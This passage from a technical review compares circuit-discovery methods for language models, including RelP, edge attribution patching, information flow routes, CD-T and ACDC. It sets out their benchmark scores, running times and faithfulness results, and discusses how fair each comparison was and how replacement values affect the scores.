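Much of the earlier work on circuits uses larger components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides standard tasks for comparing methods at that level, and Arora and colleagues ran RelP on those for Llama 3.1. The benchmark builds circuits of every size, from empty to the full model, and replaces the values on connections outside each circuit with counterfactual ones. The score is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the circuit grew, the score would be 0.5.

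| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| the same with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
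| random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP's average on this benchmark is tied with that of edge attribution patching, which did better on two of the five tasks, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. They also reported the best of several versions of RelP. Ordinary gradients failed completely for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large but were good enough here, possibly because most components in this test are attention heads, where RelP has the smallest advantage.

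Information flow routes did little better than random on average, and slightly worse than random on two tasks. The test puts them at a disadvantage because it uses counterfactual values, which favour components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Information flow routes use only one prompt and are meant to find everything that contributed to the prediction.

### The 2024 comparisons with ACDC

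Developers first presented these methods mainly as faster alternatives to ACDC. In 2024, Ferrando and Voita reported that information flow routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples of indirect object identification, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. They took the ACDC figure from the ACDC paper instead of running ACDC on the same computer, so the ratio of about 100 is only a rough guide.

The two approaches found many of the same heads, but the routes also included several heads that were not in the circuit from patching. The extra heads appeared in nearly every prediction, including those for prompts with three different names. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared on those prompts, the extra heads were no longer included. The methods disagreed because the routes included general-purpose heads, which patching does not detect when they do the same thing on both of the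 prompts being compared.

*The Same But Different* (2024) used information flow routes alongside path patching to study language models in several languages, and found a similar pattern. The routes didn't need matched input pairs, but they tended to produce larger circuits with more general-purpose components. Both methods supported the paper's main claims, except where it notes otherwise.

Ferrando and Voita also argued that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrasting prompt. Their example was the task of completing a span of years with a later year. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task by patching from prompts whose start year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important on those prompts as on the original ones, which makes sense because the model still has to rule out 00. When the start year ended in 00, every ending except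 00 was acceptable, and the heads became less important.

Ferrando and Voita compared their own importance scores on the two kinds of prompt and did not rerun the patches, so this example doesn't directly show that patching gives different results for 01 and 00. A head can be important on two prompts while conveying different information on each, and patching would detect that difference. Wang and colleagues' patches, which changed a name's identity, its position or both, are more direct evidence that the choice of counterfactual matters.

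In the same year, Hsu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of CD-T with ACDC and edge attribution patching. They ran all three methods on the same type of GPU for three tasks: indirect object identification, spans of years and Python documentation. Each method ranked attention heads, and Hsu and colleagues measured how well each ranking separated the heads in the known circuits from the rest.

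CD-T had an average AUROC of 0.97 and took seconds. Edge attribution patching was about as fast but slightly less accurate on the first two tasks. ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate on any task. CD-T was especially good at finding backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely, which the other methods tended to miss.

Hsu and colleagues also ablated the heads outside each circuit. On all three tasks, as they added heads in order of importance, CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than edge attribution patching. They left ACDC out of this test because it would have taken too long. CD-T's circuits were also more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones had about 60% of the model's heads. But the circuits researchers had assembled by hand did better than CD-T's at the same size.

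### Later tests of CD-T and ACDC

Two years later, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared these methods again in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software, CircuitKIT, runs many circuit-finding methods and tests the results in the same way. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with 15 heads from the known circuit. They also tested circuits after removing the lowest-ranked 30% of components. The times in the table include the tests.

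| Method | Known heads found | Score with counterfactual values | Score with zeros | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edge attribution patching | 9 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 s |
| the same with integrated gradients | 9 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 s |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 s |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 s |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 s |

CD-T was again the fastest, but it found none of the known heads. Of the 15 components it selected, 12 were MLP blocks, which Hsu and colleagues had excluded from their search, and three were heads outside the known circuit. CD-T's earlier success at recovering circuits may therefore have depended partly on limiting the search to attention heads. Selecting MLP blocks isn't necessarily wrong, though, since CD-T had the best score when the removed components were set to zero, and Wang and colleagues had found that the model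 does badly at this task without its first MLP block.

Seth and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to ACDC. ACDC searches for a set of connections, and the search determines how many to keep. CircuitKIT converted ACDC's result to a ranking of components and kept a fixed number of them. The low scores reflect this conversion as well as the search.

Seth and colleagues also tested the rankings by using them to shrink a model. They removed the lowest-ranked 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then measured how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions it kept. With IBCircuit's ranking, the model kept 98.6% of its accuracy. It kept 86.6% with edge attribution patching, 57.1% with the version that uses integrated gradients, 50.2% with CD-T, and 51.9% with a random ranking. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher faithfulness scores from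 patching tended to do worse after removal (rank correlation −0.78). This was a single run with one model and one task, but it shows that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that the lowest-ranked components can be safely removed.

### A circuit with 825,754 units

CircuitKIT can also rank much smaller units. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues kept 825,754 of 1,179,648 units (70%). Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in a larger model, so the two results seem to conflict.

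Seth and colleagues decided in advance to remove 30% of the units, the same percentage they used for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the remaining 70% doesn't measure how many units the task needs. Arora and colleagues tried many sizes and looked for the smallest circuit that worked well. A much smaller circuit might also have worked in Llama-3.2-1B, but Seth and colleagues didn't look for one.

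The units were different too. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 in total. The other 1,048,576 units, about 89% of all units, are individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads. Arora and colleagues left attention intact, so their circuits didn't need to include them.

The studies also used different tasks and scoring methods. Choosing the right name requires comparing several earlier words, whereas the simplest agreement task depends on a single noun. Seth and colleagues scored units with edge attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients, while RelP produced the 200-neuron circuits.

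They also replaced the removed units in different ways. Arora and colleagues mostly used averages. Seth and colleagues used counterfactual values and zeros, which gave very different scores for the same circuits:

| Scoring method | Units | Score with counterfactual values | Score with zeros | Time to find circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edge attribution patching | small units | 0.89 | −0.35 | 77 s |
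| the same with integrated gradients | small units | 1.00 | 0.24 | 147 s |
| edge attribution patching | heads and MLP blocks | 0.96 | 0.22 | 82 s |
| the same with integrated gradients | heads and MLP blocks | 1.00 | 0.35 | 140 s |

The negative score means the circuit did worse than the full model does on the counterfactual prompts. The full model gave the right name a logit 1.69 higher than the wrong one, while the circuit gave it a logit 0.57 lower. The same circuit appears to explain most of the behaviour when tested only with counterfactual values, but appears to get the task backwards when tested only with zeros.

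The replacement value also affected scores for larger units. Seth and colleagues ran edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on heads and MLP blocks in six model families, using two tasks. All 12 circuits scored at least 0.91 with counterfactual values, but their scores with zeros ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Zeros have known problems, so a low score with them doesn't necessarily mean that the method chose the wrong components. Still, any score is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

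### Which comparisons were on equal terms

The fairest comparison for neurons is between RelP and integrated gradients, because Arora and colleagues tested both with the same model, sentences and ablations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP and attribution patching fairly, checking both against the same real patches. Hsu and colleagues used CD-T and edge attribution patching to rank the same heads on the same hardware, but the known circuits they used as a reference came from patching and may be incomplete.

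The comparisons with ACDC are less fair. Ferrando and Voita used a published running time for ACDC, and CircuitKIT converted ACDC's result into a form that ACDC wasn't designed to produce. Information flow routes had a similar disadvantage on the benchmark, because the test depended on a second prompt that the method doesn't use.

None of these studies compared RelP with a search that patches neurons one by one. Integrated gradients and attribution patching only estimate what such a search would find. The ablation tests show that the neurons RelP selects are enough for the task, but a full search might find a smaller set, or a different one that works equally well.

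The table lists the main results. In the third column, "no" means the method can find a circuit without counterfactual inputs, even if the test requires them.

| Method and study | Unit | Needs counterfactual inputs? | Cost | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) | MLP outputs | yes | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | correlation with real patches, GPT-2 Large | 0.956 |
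| attribution patching (same study) | MLP outputs | yes | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | same | 0.006 |
| RelP (Arora and colleagues) | neurons | no | 1 backward pass | ablation with averages | nearly perfect with about 200 neurons |
| integrated gradients (same study) | neurons | no | 10 backward passes | same | more neurons needed |
| RelP (same study) | connections between heads and MLP blocks | yes | not reported | distance from a faithfulness of 1 (0 is best) | 0.08 |
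| edge attribution patching (same study) | connections between heads and MLP blocks | yes | not reported | same | 0.08 |
| information flow routes (same study) | connections between heads and MLP blocks | no | not reported | same | 0.59 |
| information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita) | residual stream vectors | no | 5 s | comparison with known circuits | most known heads, plus general-purpose ones |
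| CD-T (Hsu and colleagues) | attention heads | no | seconds | AUROC for known circuits | 0.97 on average |
| CD-T (Seth and colleagues) | heads and MLP blocks | no | 25 s | known heads among the top 15 | 0 |
| ACDC (same study) | heads and MLP blocks | yes | 3,322 s | same | 2 |
| edge attribution patching (same study) | heads and MLP blocks | yes | 66 s | same | 9 |
| edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (same study) | neurons and numbers in head outputs | yes | 147 s | replacement with counterfactual values, then zeros | 1.00, then 0.24, with 70% of units kept |
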